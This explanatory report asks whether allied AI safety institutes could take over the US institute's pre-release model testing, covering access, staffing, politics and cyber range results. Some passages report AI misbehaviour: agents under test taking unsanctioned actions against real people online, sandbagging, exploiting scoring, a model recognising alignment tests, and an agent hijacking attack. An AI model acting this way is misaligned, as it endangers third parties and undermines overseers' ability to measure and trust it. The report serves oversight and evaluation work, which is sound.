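# Can the UK, Canadian and Australian AI safety institutes replace the US institute in testing models before release?

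## What is a pre-deployment evaluation, and what would replacing an institute involve?

A pre-deployment evaluation tests an AI model's capabilities, safeguards or behaviour before the company that developed it releases it. Safeguards are the refusals, filters and monitoring that a developer adds to prevent misuse. Developers run some of these tests themselves and pay private firms to run others. Since 2023, some governments have run them too, through technical bodies generally known as AI safety institutes.

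The American institute is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a measurement agency within the Department of Commerce. It was called the US AI Safety Institute until June 2025, when it became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. (Some titles shorten the new name to CAISI, which is also the Canadian institute's acronym.) The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) is a directorate of the country's science and technology department. The Canadian and Australian institutes are younger. Most of the leading developers are American companies, so if the US institute stopped, shrank or withdrew from cooperation, the other three would face the unusual task of testing another country's products before release.

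Governments have two main reasons to test models that developers have already tested. An outside tester has no commercial stake in the result, and a state body can bring in national security expertise, as UK AISI's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* explained in October 2024. UK AISI described itself in *AI Safety Institute approach to evaluations* (2024) as a secondary check and not a regulator. It does not declare any system "safe", and it leaves release decisions to the developer.

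### How the institutes began

The British government launched its institute in November 2023 at the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, where a number of countries and the leading companies recognised the importance of collaborating on tests of the next generation of models. The United States founded its own institute, and the two signed an agreement to work together in April 2024. A second summit followed in Seoul in May. Ilott and Leung's *Our First Year*, the UK institute's account of its start, reports that 16 companies committed there to identify, assess and manage the risks of their models, and that 28 international partners agreed that models should not show certain capabilities, such as help with chemical and biological weapons, without appropriate mitigations.

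Canada announced its institute on 12 November 2024. The federal industry department leads it, and *Government of Canada announces Canadian AI Safety Institute* (Brooks, 2024) describes two research arms, one at the National Research Council and one at CIFAR, a research organisation that several Canadian governments support. Australia promised an institute at Seoul and announced one 18 months later. In his *Doorstop on funding an AI Safety Institute*, Tim Ayres, the Australian Minister for Industry and Innovation, said the institute would test and monitor models, advise the government and start work early in 2026. By then the institutes already had an international network, which first met in November 2024.

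### One evaluation, step by step

The UK institute's cyber test of Claude Mythos Preview, a model Anthropic announced on 7 April 2026, shows how the technical steps work. Other cases show the steps around them.

An evaluation starts with a memorandum in which a developer agrees to let an institute test its models, though no law requires it to. The US institute works under such agreements, the newest of which appear in NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. According to OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025), the company requires private testers to sign non-disclosure agreements and get its approval before publishing. Institutes want confidentiality too, because a developer that knew the test questions could tune a model to pass. UK AISI therefore mentions guarantees that the developer will not log the test.

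Next the developer gives the testers access to the model. OpenAI reported in the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025) that it gave testers early checkpoints of its o3 model (versions saved before the model was final) and then the launch candidates. How long the testers have the model matters a lot. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI treats 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations. The UK institute had a week or less for Claude Sonnet 4.5, according to *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026).

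The testers also choose which risks to examine. For o3, the US institute tested cyber and biological capabilities, while the UK institute tested cyber, chemical and biological capabilities, the model's ability to act autonomously, and an early version of the safeguards. Each choice is based on a risk model, an account of who might do harm, by what steps, and which of those steps an AI model could make easier. For example, if the risk model assumes an inexperienced attacker, the test prompts should read as though an inexperienced person wrote them.

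Then come the tasks. UK AISI uses four main forms:

- sets of questions that another language model marks against experts' rubrics;
- agent tasks, in which the model uses software tools to reach a goal over many steps;
- red teaming, in which specialists spend time trying to draw dangerous help out of the model;
- uplift studies, which compare people who have the model with people who have only existing tools such as internet search.

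Testers gave Mythos Preview agent tasks. Some were capture-the-flag challenges, where the model must break into a target system and retrieve a hidden string of text. Others used a cyber range, a simulated computer network for measuring how well a model can carry out an attack. The institute writes, reviews and approves its tests and a draft of the report before it receives a model, so that it can spend its short time with the model running the tests.

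Testers must decide how many tokens and how much time to use when running the model. Tokens are the word fragments that language models read and write. UK AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* describes ten attempts at a range called "The Last Ones", each with up to 100 million tokens. In 2024 the institute planned three tiers of testing: a light automated tier that takes one to two weeks, including checking and reporting; a standard tier whose tests take another week or two; and an elevated tier with full expert red teaming, which can take several weeks. A week with Claude Sonnet 4.5 is barely enough for the lightest tier. The tiers were an aspiration, and the institute may well have become faster since, but uplift studies can't be sped up much.

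A raw score means little without something to compare it with. "The Last Ones" has 32 steps, from first reconnaissance to control of a whole corporate network, and the institute estimates that a human would need 20 hours to complete it. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it, succeeding in three of ten attempts and completing 22 steps on average. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. But the test network had no active defenders, and the model was not penalized for setting off alarms. UK AISI concluded that the model could attack small, weakly defended company networks once it had access to them, but that the test could not show whether it would succeed against well-defended ones.

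The institute gives its findings to the developer, ideally early enough for the developer to change something, and to its own government. It publishes only some of them, and does so last. UK AISI said from the outset that it would publish only some results and would withhold proprietary, sensitive or security-related material. For Mythos Preview, it published scores, limits and some advice to organisations, mostly about basic precautions such as installing security updates. A private tester's results may instead appear in the developer's own documents. For example, OpenAI included results from Irregular, a security laboratory, in its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026).

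### What each level of access lets a tester find out

The least access a tester can have is to the public version that customers use. Testing it shows how the product behaves with its safeguards on, but it is a poor guide to what the model can do, because a refusal looks the same whether or not the model could have done the task. The public version is also available only once the model has been released.

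Developers can remove that ambiguity by giving testers a version without safeguards. They can supply a "helpful-only" model, which has not been trained to refuse harmful requests, and switch off the classifiers, separate filters that block dangerous questions or answers. UK AISI regards access to this version, alongside the one meant for release, as essential. Testers can then compare the two to see what an attacker might gain and how much of that the safeguards prevent. In a cyber test that OpenAI described in August 2026, UK AISI disabled the cyber classifiers on GPT-5.6 Sol for this purpose.

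A further layer is the model's internal reasoning, the intermediate steps (known as a chain of thought) that many current models write out before they answer. These steps can show things that the answer conceals, above all "sandbagging", when a model deliberately does worse on a test than it could. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) describes a test in which Apollo Research, a private tester, put GPT-5.5 in a situation where high scores might lead to the removal of its abilities or block its deployment. The model still answered correctly, which is reassuring. But its reasoning, which a tester with only the answers would not have seen, showed moderate or stronger signs that it recognised an alignment test in 52% of those samples, against none in the comparison condition.

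Charnock and colleagues count everything so far as black-box access, because the tester only sends text in and reads text out. Most outside testers get this level of access today, according to *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026). Grey-box access adds a partial view of the internals. The tester might see the probability that the model assigns to each possible next word, which gives a more accurate estimate of how often the model would do something than sampling answers does. Or the tester might fine-tune the model (train it further on chosen examples) to find out what a determined user could get it to do.

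White-box access lets testers examine the whole system, including the weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) and the activity they produce as the model runs. Testers can then search for abilities that never appear in ordinary answers. A leak at this level would also harm the developer most, because someone with enough access might reconstruct or steal the model. Testers can work without taking the weights away, either through a controlled connection to the developer's servers or on its premises. Charnock and colleagues suggest white-box access for models with large jumps in capability and for cases where the release decision depends on the result. They rely on published research and discussions with experts rather than a trial of their own, so it remains uncertain how much more testers would find in practice with each extra level of access.

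Evaluators benefit from the developer's documents and from conversation with the developer, as well as from access to the model. When the UK institute tested OpenAI's protections against biological misuse in 2025 by attacking them, it had access to prototypes of the safeguards, the company's internal policy guidance and the reasoning of the models that monitor users. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) credits this access, which no real attacker would have, with making the search for weaknesses more efficient.

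### Research is easier to move than release testing

Much of an institute's work is evaluation research, which develops new methods, tasks and tools that do not depend on any one launch. The UK institute built Inspect, a free software framework for running tests, and Ilott and Leung report that other governments and some leading developers use it. UK AISI has since released optstop, a tool that stops repeating a test once the estimate is precise or stable enough. Evaluation research also includes some studies of models. UK AISI compared open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, with closed ones on cyber tasks, and found that two recent open models performed like closed models from four to seven months earlier. The comparison required skill and computing power but no early access to models.

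A release test examines a particular model to inform the decision about whether to release it. The developer sets the deadline and controls whether anyone outside the company gets the model. With enough money and people, a laboratory in Montréal or Canberra could take over a research programme without asking OpenAI or Anthropic, but it could take over a release test only if the developer provided the model.

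Research and release testing partly overlap. Release tests become outdated without research to improve them. After Mythos Preview, UK AISI expected that ranges without defenders would soon be too easy to tell the best models apart. Some of the most useful work is also an ongoing collaboration rather than a general study or a single test. UK AISI's work on OpenAI's biological safeguards began in May 2025 and ran through two product launches, with meetings roughly every week. OpenAI concluded that ongoing work like this can go deeper than one-off tests before release.

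### What a replacement would need

A replacement institute would first need access to models, early enough and deep enough for its tests. Under a voluntary agreement, the developer decides whether to give that access. Without it, even a well-equipped institute can do research but cannot test an unreleased model.

A replacement institute would also need staff, computing power and money. UK AISI has over 100 technical staff. Computing power affects the findings. When UK AISI raised the token budget on its cyber ranges from 10 million to 100 million, performance improved by up to 59% and was still rising. A tester limited to the smaller budget will underestimate what a model can do. A replacement would need secure facilities too, because testing for dangerous capabilities carries the risk that AI agents will act outside the test. In August 2026 UK AISI reported that in 10 of 122 runs of a cyber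 challenge, AI agents under test had taken unsanctioned action on the live internet against real people and organisations.

Testers also need specialist knowledge and, for some tests, classified knowledge. A biologist is needed to judge whether a model's answer would help someone make a pathogen. Testers may also need intelligence that a government does not share widely to know which missing step has held back hostile groups. UK AISI notes that detailed risk modelling often requires highly sensitive information about how harm could be caused and who might cause it.

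Sound testing methods are harder to develop than they seem. A model can score too high if it finds a shortcut or saw the answers in training, and too low if it refuses the task, deliberately underperforms ("sandbagging") or is given a faulty task. These errors can be large. According to OpenAI, the research group METR first estimated that GPT-5.4 could complete tasks that take a person about 13 hours. The estimate fell to about 6 hours after human reviewers excluded successes that came from exploiting the scoring.

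Finally, there must be a way for findings to change what a developer or government does. In 2025 the US institute found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that operates a computer on the user's behalf. Its team combined them with a hijacking technique into an attack that worked about half the time and could have given an outsider control of the computer systems the agent could reach in that session. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day. The UK institute's work on biological safeguards produced more than a dozen vulnerability reports, and OpenAI changed its products, enforcement and classifiers in response. Both examples come from OpenAI's own account of partnerships it chose to enter, which describes repairs but mentions no launch delayed by a finding. For GPT-6 Astra in 2026, an internal report on safeguards informed the recommendation of the company's Safety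 Advisory Group, and OpenAI's leadership then decided that the protections were sufficient for release. An outside tester has to reach those people or a government that is able and willing to act.

### Three cases

How much of this the allies would have to provide depends on what happens to the US institute.

If the US institute closed, its agreements with developers would presumably lapse, its specialists would leave, and the US government would lose the office it has designated as the industry's main point of contact for testing. The allies would have to meet all five needs on their own and persuade each developer to sign new agreements or widen old ones. Even if the British or Canadian institute produced a complete set of results, someone in the US government would still have to read them.

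If the US institute shrinks, it keeps its agreements and its links to classified work but has less capacity. It might test fewer models, stop testing for some risks, or finish its reports after the models are released. The allies could then take over particular tests, as long as the Americans told them which ones they had dropped. This would be much less work than replacing the whole institute.

The US institute might also keep testing at full strength but stop cooperating with the other three. The US government would still see the results, so it would not need a replacement. The UK, Canada and Australia, however, would no longer receive the institute's findings and methods or take part in joint exercises. They would need enough access and expertise of their own to learn what American models can do before those models reach their citizens.

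## What does the US institute do, and how secure is its future?

The US institute tests AI models for a short list of national security risks, and five American developers have agreed to let it do so before release. It was growing in May 2026, when it announced agreements with three of those developers in a single day. By November it was shrinking, had no permanent director and had stopped publishing its research, and White House officials had become involved in running it. Closure is still hypothetical, but the other two cases, an institute with less capacity and one that keeps its findings from outsiders, have already partly happened.

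### From "safety" to "Super Intelligence"

NIST set up the institute in November 2023, following an executive order on AI from President Joe Biden. The order also required companies to share safety data on their advanced systems with the federal government, as Broadband Breakfast noted in *AI Safety Institute Renamed Center for AI Standards and Innovation* (2025). The institute's job was to assess the risks of AI, publish safety benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks) and convene a consortium on responsible development. It worked with more than 200 partners, including universities, companies and foreign allies.

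Within hours of taking office in January 2025, President Donald Trump repealed Biden's order, which had led to the institute's creation. The institute continued to operate, but its position was visibly weaker. None of its staff attended the AI summit in Paris that February, although Vice President JD Vance represented the United States there. Investing News Network, in *Trump Admin Strips "Safety" from AI Oversight Institute in Move to Rebrand*, later called that absence one of the early signs of a change of direction.

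Howard Lutnick, the Secretary of Commerce, announced the change on 3 June 2025. The title of the Commerce Department's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* promised a "pro-innovation, pro-science" centre, and Lutnick complained that others had used national security as a pretext for censorship and regulation. He gave the institute a new set of duties, which today's version of its web page, NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, sets out in six points:

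- develop guidelines for measuring and improving the security of AI systems, and help industry write voluntary standards;
- make voluntary agreements with developers and private testers, and lead unclassified evaluations of capabilities that might threaten national security;
- assess the capabilities of American and adversary systems, the adoption of foreign ones, and the state of international competition;
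- look for security flaws, hidden backdoors and malign foreign influence in adversaries' systems;
- coordinate tests and test methods with other parts of government, including the Departments of Defense, Energy and Homeland Security and the intelligence agencies;
- represent American interests abroad against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation", and work for American dominance of international standards.

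The allies would not want to replace all of the institute's work. Its last duty includes opposing foreign governments' rules for American technology, which the British and Canadian governments presumably would not want to continue. They would miss the second duty, testing unreleased models, and the fifth, providing a link to the rest of the US government.

The testing duty is also narrower than "pre-deployment evaluation" suggests. The institute is to focus on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". This wording allows for other risks but does not mention a model's ability to act autonomously, which the UK institute tested in OpenAI's o3. If the US institute stopped testing, the largest gap would be in the three named fields.

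The institute kept testing models after the 2025 change, although observers had expected a turn from AI safety to AI acceleration, Axios reported in *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*. Tom's Hardware similarly found in *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models* that the rhetoric had shifted but the core function had largely stayed the same. The AI Action Plan that Trump announced in July 2025 also gave the institute a leading role in national security assessments.

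The latest name came from a government-wide change in vocabulary. In late September 2026 Trump signed an executive order telling federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" or "SI" instead of "artificial intelligence" or "AI". Tom's Hardware's *Trump tells federal agencies to use the term 'Super Intelligence'* quotes the order's reasoning that the new term better captures the technology's promise. For now the new term covers the same systems. The order uses the existing statutory definition of artificial intelligence and asks officials to work on a possible new one within 60 days, according to TechRadar's *Elon Musk is renaming SpaceXAI to match Trump's new 'Super Intelligence Force'*.

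The Center for AI Standards and Innovation had been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence by 12 October 2026, when Reuters used the new name. The September order probably prompted the renaming. The institute's remit seems to be the same, since the duties on its page closely follow those of June 2025, with "SI" in place of "AI". The important changes came from instructions and appointments.

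### What the agreements provide

OpenAI and Anthropic made the first agreements with the institute in 2024, covering joint safety assessments and research into reducing risks, as The Decoder reported in *US government now has pre-release access to AI models*. On 5 May 2026 the institute announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. It had also renegotiated the two older agreements to fit Lutnick's directives and the Action Plan, and a spokesperson told Axios that both partnerships were continuing. Tom's Hardware concluded that every major American developer now took part, but it did not count Meta.

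Under the agreements, the institute can test a model before and after its public release and do research with the developer. Developers frequently supply versions with reduced or removed safeguards. NIST says evaluators from across the government may take part. They regularly give feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce, a group of national security experts from several agencies that the institute convenes. The agreements also allow testing in classified environments.

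This arrangement would be hard to rebuild abroad. An ally could in principle sign a memorandum with each of the five developers, but it could not offer them a single office through which the Pentagon, the Energy Department and the intelligence agencies all look at the same model. A developer that wants to know the US government's concerns has a reason to go to that office, whatever it thinks of testing in general.

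Microsoft has given a more practical reason. It expected the government's tests to help it find risks in its Copilot assistant early, including possible AI-driven cyberattacks, according to Jurnalul's *Guvernul SUA intensifică supravegherea inteligenței artificiale dezvoltate de companiile tech*, a Romanian report based on Euronews. A competent foreign institute could help with that too.

Jurnalul also reported that American officials had not said which models they had tested or what the renegotiation had changed. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether the developers promised a minimum number of days with each model or agreed to wait for the results. The word "voluntary" suggests that they promised neither, and that any of the five could leave.

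In practice, the developers may feel less free than that. The institute belongs to the Commerce Department, which placed export controls on Anthropic in June 2026. Citing Politico, Financial Express reported in *Who is Chris Fall?* that Fall, then the institute's director, held discussions with senior Anthropic executives as the department looked for a way to restore access to the company's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models. A company whose products depend on the department's decisions has good reason to stay on friendly terms with its testers. No allied institute's parent body has that power over an American company's exports.

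### What it has tested, and what anyone can read

By 5 May 2026 the institute had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of leading models that had not yet been released. NIST gave only a combined total for tests done before and after release.

The public can see far less of the testing, and much of what is known about American models comes from their developers. OpenAI described the institute's tests of o3 and the flaws the institute found in ChatGPT Agent. Jurnalul reported that the company had confirmed handing over GPT-5.5 for national security testing before launch. These accounts do not give readers a set of published government results to compare across models.

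The institute has published evaluations of Chinese models under its own name. One considered what DeepSeek's models might mean for national security and compared them with leading American models. MeriTalk's *Obernolte Plans to Introduce Bill to Permanently Establish CAISI* singled out that report as notable. Another evaluation covers GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that Z.ai released on 16 June 2026.

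These two are also the easiest to replace, because a British or Canadian team could run the same kind of comparison on open-weight models without a developer's permission. The institute does not publish most of the tests that depend on its agreements. If it closed, the public would first notice the missing reports on Chinese models, but losing the unpublished tests would matter more.

Some of the institute's work is on methods and tools. Its research blog has covered cheating in tests of AI agents. In March 2026 the institute began working with the nonprofit OpenMined on ways to evaluate a system while keeping data confidential. *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies* (Edwards, 2026) also lists an initiative on standards meant to make AI agents secure and able to work with one another.

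The same month, the institute signed a memorandum with the General Services Administration, which runs USAi, a platform where federal agencies try out generative AI tools. *GSA, CAISI Partner to Advance Federal AI Evaluation* (Smith, 2026) describes the institute's part: frameworks for measuring security and reliability in daily use, guidelines for assessments before deployment, and tools for checking performance afterwards. This work is useful to the government as a customer, but an ally would learn little from it about the next unreleased model.

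A newer, more relevant product is DualChem, a benchmark that Scale, an AI company in San Francisco, published in October 2026 through a partnership with the institute. It is meant to help government agencies judge how risky a model is in chemistry, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026). So the institute's partnerships were still producing results that autumn, even though its own reports had stopped.

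### The order to stop publishing

On 2 June 2026 the White House issued an executive order asking for early access to AI models for oversight. Within about a week, officials including Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, had told the institute to stop publishing its model assessments while the government put the order into effect. *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, a Wall Street Journal story carried by the Hindustan Times, attributes this account to people familiar with the matter. The White House also had the institute take down its announcement of the Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI agreements. The removal did not itself cancel the agreements, and the institute kept testing models internally.

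The dispute was about who should do the testing. Cairncross and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wanted security considerations to play a larger part. Some other officials were annoyed because they thought the order gave a new group the work that the institute was already doing. A national security memorandum from the same week mentioned security officials in its section on AI threats but not the institute. OpenAI pressed the administration to preserve the institute's role. David Sacks, a venture capitalist who advised the White House, worried instead that too much testing by any agency could slow the release of new models.

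The halt in publishing was apparently not complete, because the assessment of GLM-5.2 must date from after it. The model was not public until 16 June. Officials may have made an exception for Chinese models, since publishing those results embarrasses no American company and reveals little about American capabilities, but this is only a guess. By August members of Congress were asking why the reports had stopped, and on 8 November the Associated Press still reported, in *Staff at the US center for AI safety*, that the office had stopped publishing its research.

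The US institute is much less useful to other countries if it doesn't share its findings. As a civilian body, it could share them with the public and other researchers, but analysts told the Journal that this was unlikely to continue if security agencies gained more control. The US government can therefore stop informing the rest of the world about American models without closing the institute or withdrawing from any international agreement.

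### Ten million dollars and three directors

The institute receives $10 million a year, which is very little for an office with agreements covering five of the world's leading developers. The Associated Press puts the UK institute's budget at roughly $80 million. It calls the US institute "tiny" and reports that people have left, but doesn't say how many.

Both critics and supporters of the institute consider it underfunded. The Federation of American Scientists' *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security* says the institute currently lacks the capacity to deal with the most extreme risks. It proposes a much larger version, "CAISI+", with its own high-security computing facilities and specialised staff. In a June 2026 policy blueprint, OpenAI asked for the institute to have more resources and responsibilities. Its chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane, said the institute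 was capable of sophisticated testing. It is unusual for a company to lobby for a better-funded examiner, though OpenAI has an interest in doing so because it already works with these testers and might fare worse with security agencies it does not know.

The US institute's small budget would also be easy to replace. The UK institute already spends several times as much, and with a modest increase it could cover the salaries and computing that $10 million buys. But more money would not give it the standing of an American government office, which seems to be largely why the US institute has achieved as much as it has.

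The institute's leadership has been unstable throughout 2026. In April the government appointed Collin Burns, a former researcher at Anthropic and OpenAI, to lead the institute, and pushed him out after four days. He had moved across the country and given up Anthropic shares to take the job. White House officials were reportedly uneasy about his ties to Anthropic because the administration was in open conflict with the company. In March the Pentagon had declared Anthropic a supply chain risk after it refused to loosen its models' limits on autonomous weapons.

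Fall replaced him and resigned in July after three months. Bennet (2026) reported in *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* that a department official indicated everyone had understood the appointment as interim. NIST's director, Arvind Raman, became acting head while keeping his existing job. He had reportedly been evaluating candidates for the permanent post, but it was still vacant in November.

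What happened to Burns may do more lasting harm than the vacancy. The people who know most about testing advanced models have often worked for the companies that make them. If a past job at the wrong developer can end an appointment within a week, good candidates will hesitate to join the US institute, and the British or Canadian institute may find it easier to hire them.

### Who gives the instructions?

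In about April 2026, Lutnick invited two White House officials to help manage the institute: Cairncross and Michael Kratsios, who directs the Office of Science and Technology Policy. In October the administration was planning to move three senior institute officials to the White House, where they would report to Cairncross and Kratsios. This comes from a Reuters summary of a report in The Information, published by CNA as *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*. A White House official attributed the plan to poor coordination with the Commerce Department and said that the institute's leaders should be closer to where the administration makes its AI decisions.

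Two former officials told the Associated Press anonymously that by November officials at the institute had been asked to report informally to a White House office. Some critics fear that political appointees will soften or suppress findings to please the industry. Others think that being closer to the president will bring the institute more prominence and perhaps more money.

Both views could turn out to be right. An evaluation that goes directly to the White House is more likely to change what the government does, and having to go through the institute, NIST and Commerce can't have helped in an emergency. But the published record so far counts against the optimists. Cairncross, one of the two men who would oversee the transferred officials, reportedly told the institute to stop publishing. Kratsios told a House hearing in January 2026 that the institute should concentrate on standards, which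 he said NIST is really good at. Neither position supports having an office that tests many models and publishes the results.

The Super Intelligence Force, a White House group that Trump created in October 2026, now sits above them. Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, leads it, and Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, is also involved. It has 120 days from early October, until around the start of February 2027, to recommend how the government should respond to advanced AI, though its charter lets the government extend its work or transfer it elsewhere. TechRadar says its remit covers cybersecurity, biosecurity, standards and how AI companies report breaches. All of these overlap with the institute's work, and the institute's place in the system remains undecided until the group makes its recommendations.

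Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal research institute, told the Associated Press that the appointments to the Force reflect a view of model safety as a matter of national security that calls for secrecy and executive discretion. If he is right, the Force is more likely to move testing towards the security agencies than to strengthen a civilian office within NIST. American testing would then continue, possibly with more money, but foreigners would see less of it.

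The developers' own plans also raise doubts about the institute's future. In September the leading companies signed a voluntary pact that relies on internal evaluations and outside auditors, and the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI have been promoting independent testing firms. Logan Koepke of Upturn, a civil rights and technology nonprofit, asked what role that leaves for government testing. One answer is that companies can restrict a private tester's access or drop the tester, though under a voluntary agreement they can do the same to the government.

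### Could Congress make it permanent?

The executive branch created the institute without a statute, and a cabinet secretary changed its name and duties with a press statement, so another statement could presumably abolish it. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican who has led the effort to write the institute into law, argued in January 2026 that it was unhealthy for every new administration to start a new agency, and that the work needed a long-term mission. Kratsios agreed that the legislation was an important part of the administration's AI agenda, so the idea has had support from both Congress and the White House.

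Obernolte and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act on 4 June, two days after the White House order. It would establish the institute in law within the Commerce Department and authorise $100 million a year for fiscal years 2027 to 2029, as FedScoop reported in *Bipartisan 'Great American AI Act' draft proposes new federal AI governance framework*. That is ten times the institute's present budget and somewhat more than the UK institute's. Congress would still have to provide the money in a separate law, because an authorisation only permits the spending.

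The draft would also change the institute's job. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue would have to be audited twice a year by private "independent verification organizations", which the institute would certify, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). The institute would still evaluate AI systems itself, but certifying auditors might leave its limited staff less time to do so.

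The institute's part of the package has moved furthest. On 25 June the House Science Committee advanced a bill to put the institute into law (Roll Call, *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science*, 2026). By then the sponsors were splitting up their draft, because a single bill would have had to pass through as many as eight committees. They moved the audits and other safety rules into the FRONTIER Act, which they introduced on 23 July and which falls under a different committee. In mid-September, Saxena (2026) found in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that none of the bills had reached the House floor. Obernolte called the process frustratingly slow. He hoped for a hearing on the FRONTIER Act in November and said the pieces could be recombined for a floor vote in December.

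The institute would probably get a legal basis more easily through a separate bill. Few people have objected to giving it one, but the draft would also bar states for three years from regulating how developers build AI models. Labour unions, consumer advocates and a group of House Democrats rejected the draft within hours. In July 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove an earlier, ten-year ban on state AI laws from another bill.

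Even if a bill had passed, it might not have prevented the events of 2026. After Congress creates and funds an office, the White House can still leave it without a director or tell it not to publish, unless the law says otherwise. A statute would protect the institute most against sudden abolition, which is currently the least likely of the three cases. If the House votes in December, it will decide on the institute's legal standing about two months before the Force's recommendations are due.

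## How much of this work can the UK institute do?

The UK institute already does most of the kinds of testing that the US institute does, and it covers more risks than the US institute. It designs its own tests and regularly tests American models before release. Its main weakness is that American companies can refuse it access. It also has trouble keeping its most dangerous tests contained. In the summer of 2026 it paused them for about two months after AI agents being tested acted against real people.

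### Mandate, staff and money

The British government founded the institute so that rapid progress in AI would not surprise the country or the world. The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* included both safety and security in the institute's scope, and both open and closed systems. In 2024, UK AISI explained that its core functions included evaluating advanced models before and after release and doing basic safety research. The government renamed it the AI Security Institute in February 2025.

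UK AISI's research stayed broad after the institute was renamed. Its posts from 2025 and 2026 cover cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, fraud, AI-generated child abuse material, political persuasion, and whether a model would sabotage safety research. One team attacks the monitoring systems that developers use internally. AISI therefore already works in all three fields named in the US institute's instructions, and would not have to enter a new field if the US institute stopped testing.

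When Ian Hogarth, the chair of UK AISI, joined the government in June 2023, the science department employed one AI researcher. A year later AISI had more than 30 technical staff, and it now has over 100. It pays less than the private sector, but *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) credits it with bringing top technical talent into government.

AISI has a budget of roughly $80 million a year, according to the Associated Press, but this does not pay for all the work it leads. Its Alignment Project, which funds research on making AI systems behave as intended, has raised £27 million with outside partners and chose its first 60 projects in February 2026.

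UK AISI describes its computing resources as "substantial", which is too vague to show whether they could handle the US institute's workload. Testing a closed model takes relatively little hardware, because the model usually runs on the developer's servers and the tester pays for tokens. AISI's own computers have to run the simulated networks and any open-weight models. For this kind of work, skilled people and time are scarcer than computing power. The successful runs in AISI's hardest cyber test cost about $7,000 in tokens altogether, judging by median costs at public prices, but building the test took five months.

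### Who gives it models

AISI has no legal power to make a company hand over a model, and Cavanaugh and Camilleri point out that only legislation could change that. It relies on voluntary agreements, as the US institute does.

At least four of the US institute's five partners also work with AISI. OpenAI was among the first companies to sign with both institutes, and Anthropic also works with AISI voluntarily. Google DeepMind, which is based in London but American-owned, signed a new research memorandum with AISI in December 2025. Microsoft agreed in May 2026 to work with AISI on testing high-risk capabilities and safeguards, and the two institutes announced their agreements with the company on the same day. The fifth partner is xAI, and AISI's posts up to November 2026 mention no partnership with it.

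All of AISI's published evaluations of named closed models cover models from OpenAI or Anthropic. It may well have tested Google's models too and given the results only to Google and the British government. To replace the US institute, AISI would need the same access at Google DeepMind and Microsoft as it has at OpenAI and Anthropic, but outsiders can't tell from its publications whether it has that access.

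### From "The Last Ones" to "Zero Energy"

AISI has published more on cyber testing than on any other area, and the quality of its tests is easiest to judge there. It uses 95 narrow tasks, at four levels of difficulty, to test individual skills such as finding flaws in software. It also uses cyber ranges to test whether a model can combine those skills into a whole attack.

"The Last Ones" belongs to the second group. Claude Mythos Preview finished this 32-step range in three of ten attempts in April 2026, and a later version of the model finished it in six of ten. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was the second model to complete it, with two successes in ten, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. With only ten attempts each, GPT-5.5's two successes and Mythos Preview's three are practically the same result. The two models also scored close together on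 the expert-level narrow tasks, where GPT-5.5 passed 71.4% on average and Mythos Preview 68.6%, compared with 52.4% for GPT-5.4. No model had by then completed "Cooling Tower", a range that simulates an industrial control system.

Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Security Institute Advocates Security Best Practices After Mythos Test* reported that AISI planned to address the limits of "The Last Ones" by simulating hardened and defended networks, with software that detects attacks on individual machines and staff who respond to attacks in real time. AISI carried out part of that plan in "Zero Energy", whose results it published on 1 December 2026.

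The range simulates the network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. AISI built it with SpecterOps, an American security firm. The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the government's cyber defence agency, helped review the security design. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* describes three separate Windows environments, for corporate work, management and research. Their protections include a dedicated computer for administrators, signed or encrypted internal traffic, and protective software on the machines. The model starts with a network connection but no login details, and must gain administrator control over the research systems.

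Unlike AISI's earlier ranges, Zero Energy has no deliberate weakness for the model to find. Its designers knew of no path through it, whereas those of "The Last Ones" had laid one out. The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) reported that designing, building and securing the range took five months. AISI had predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it, but two did the first time AISI used it.

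| Model | Runs that reached the goal | Median time | Median token cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | none | – | – |

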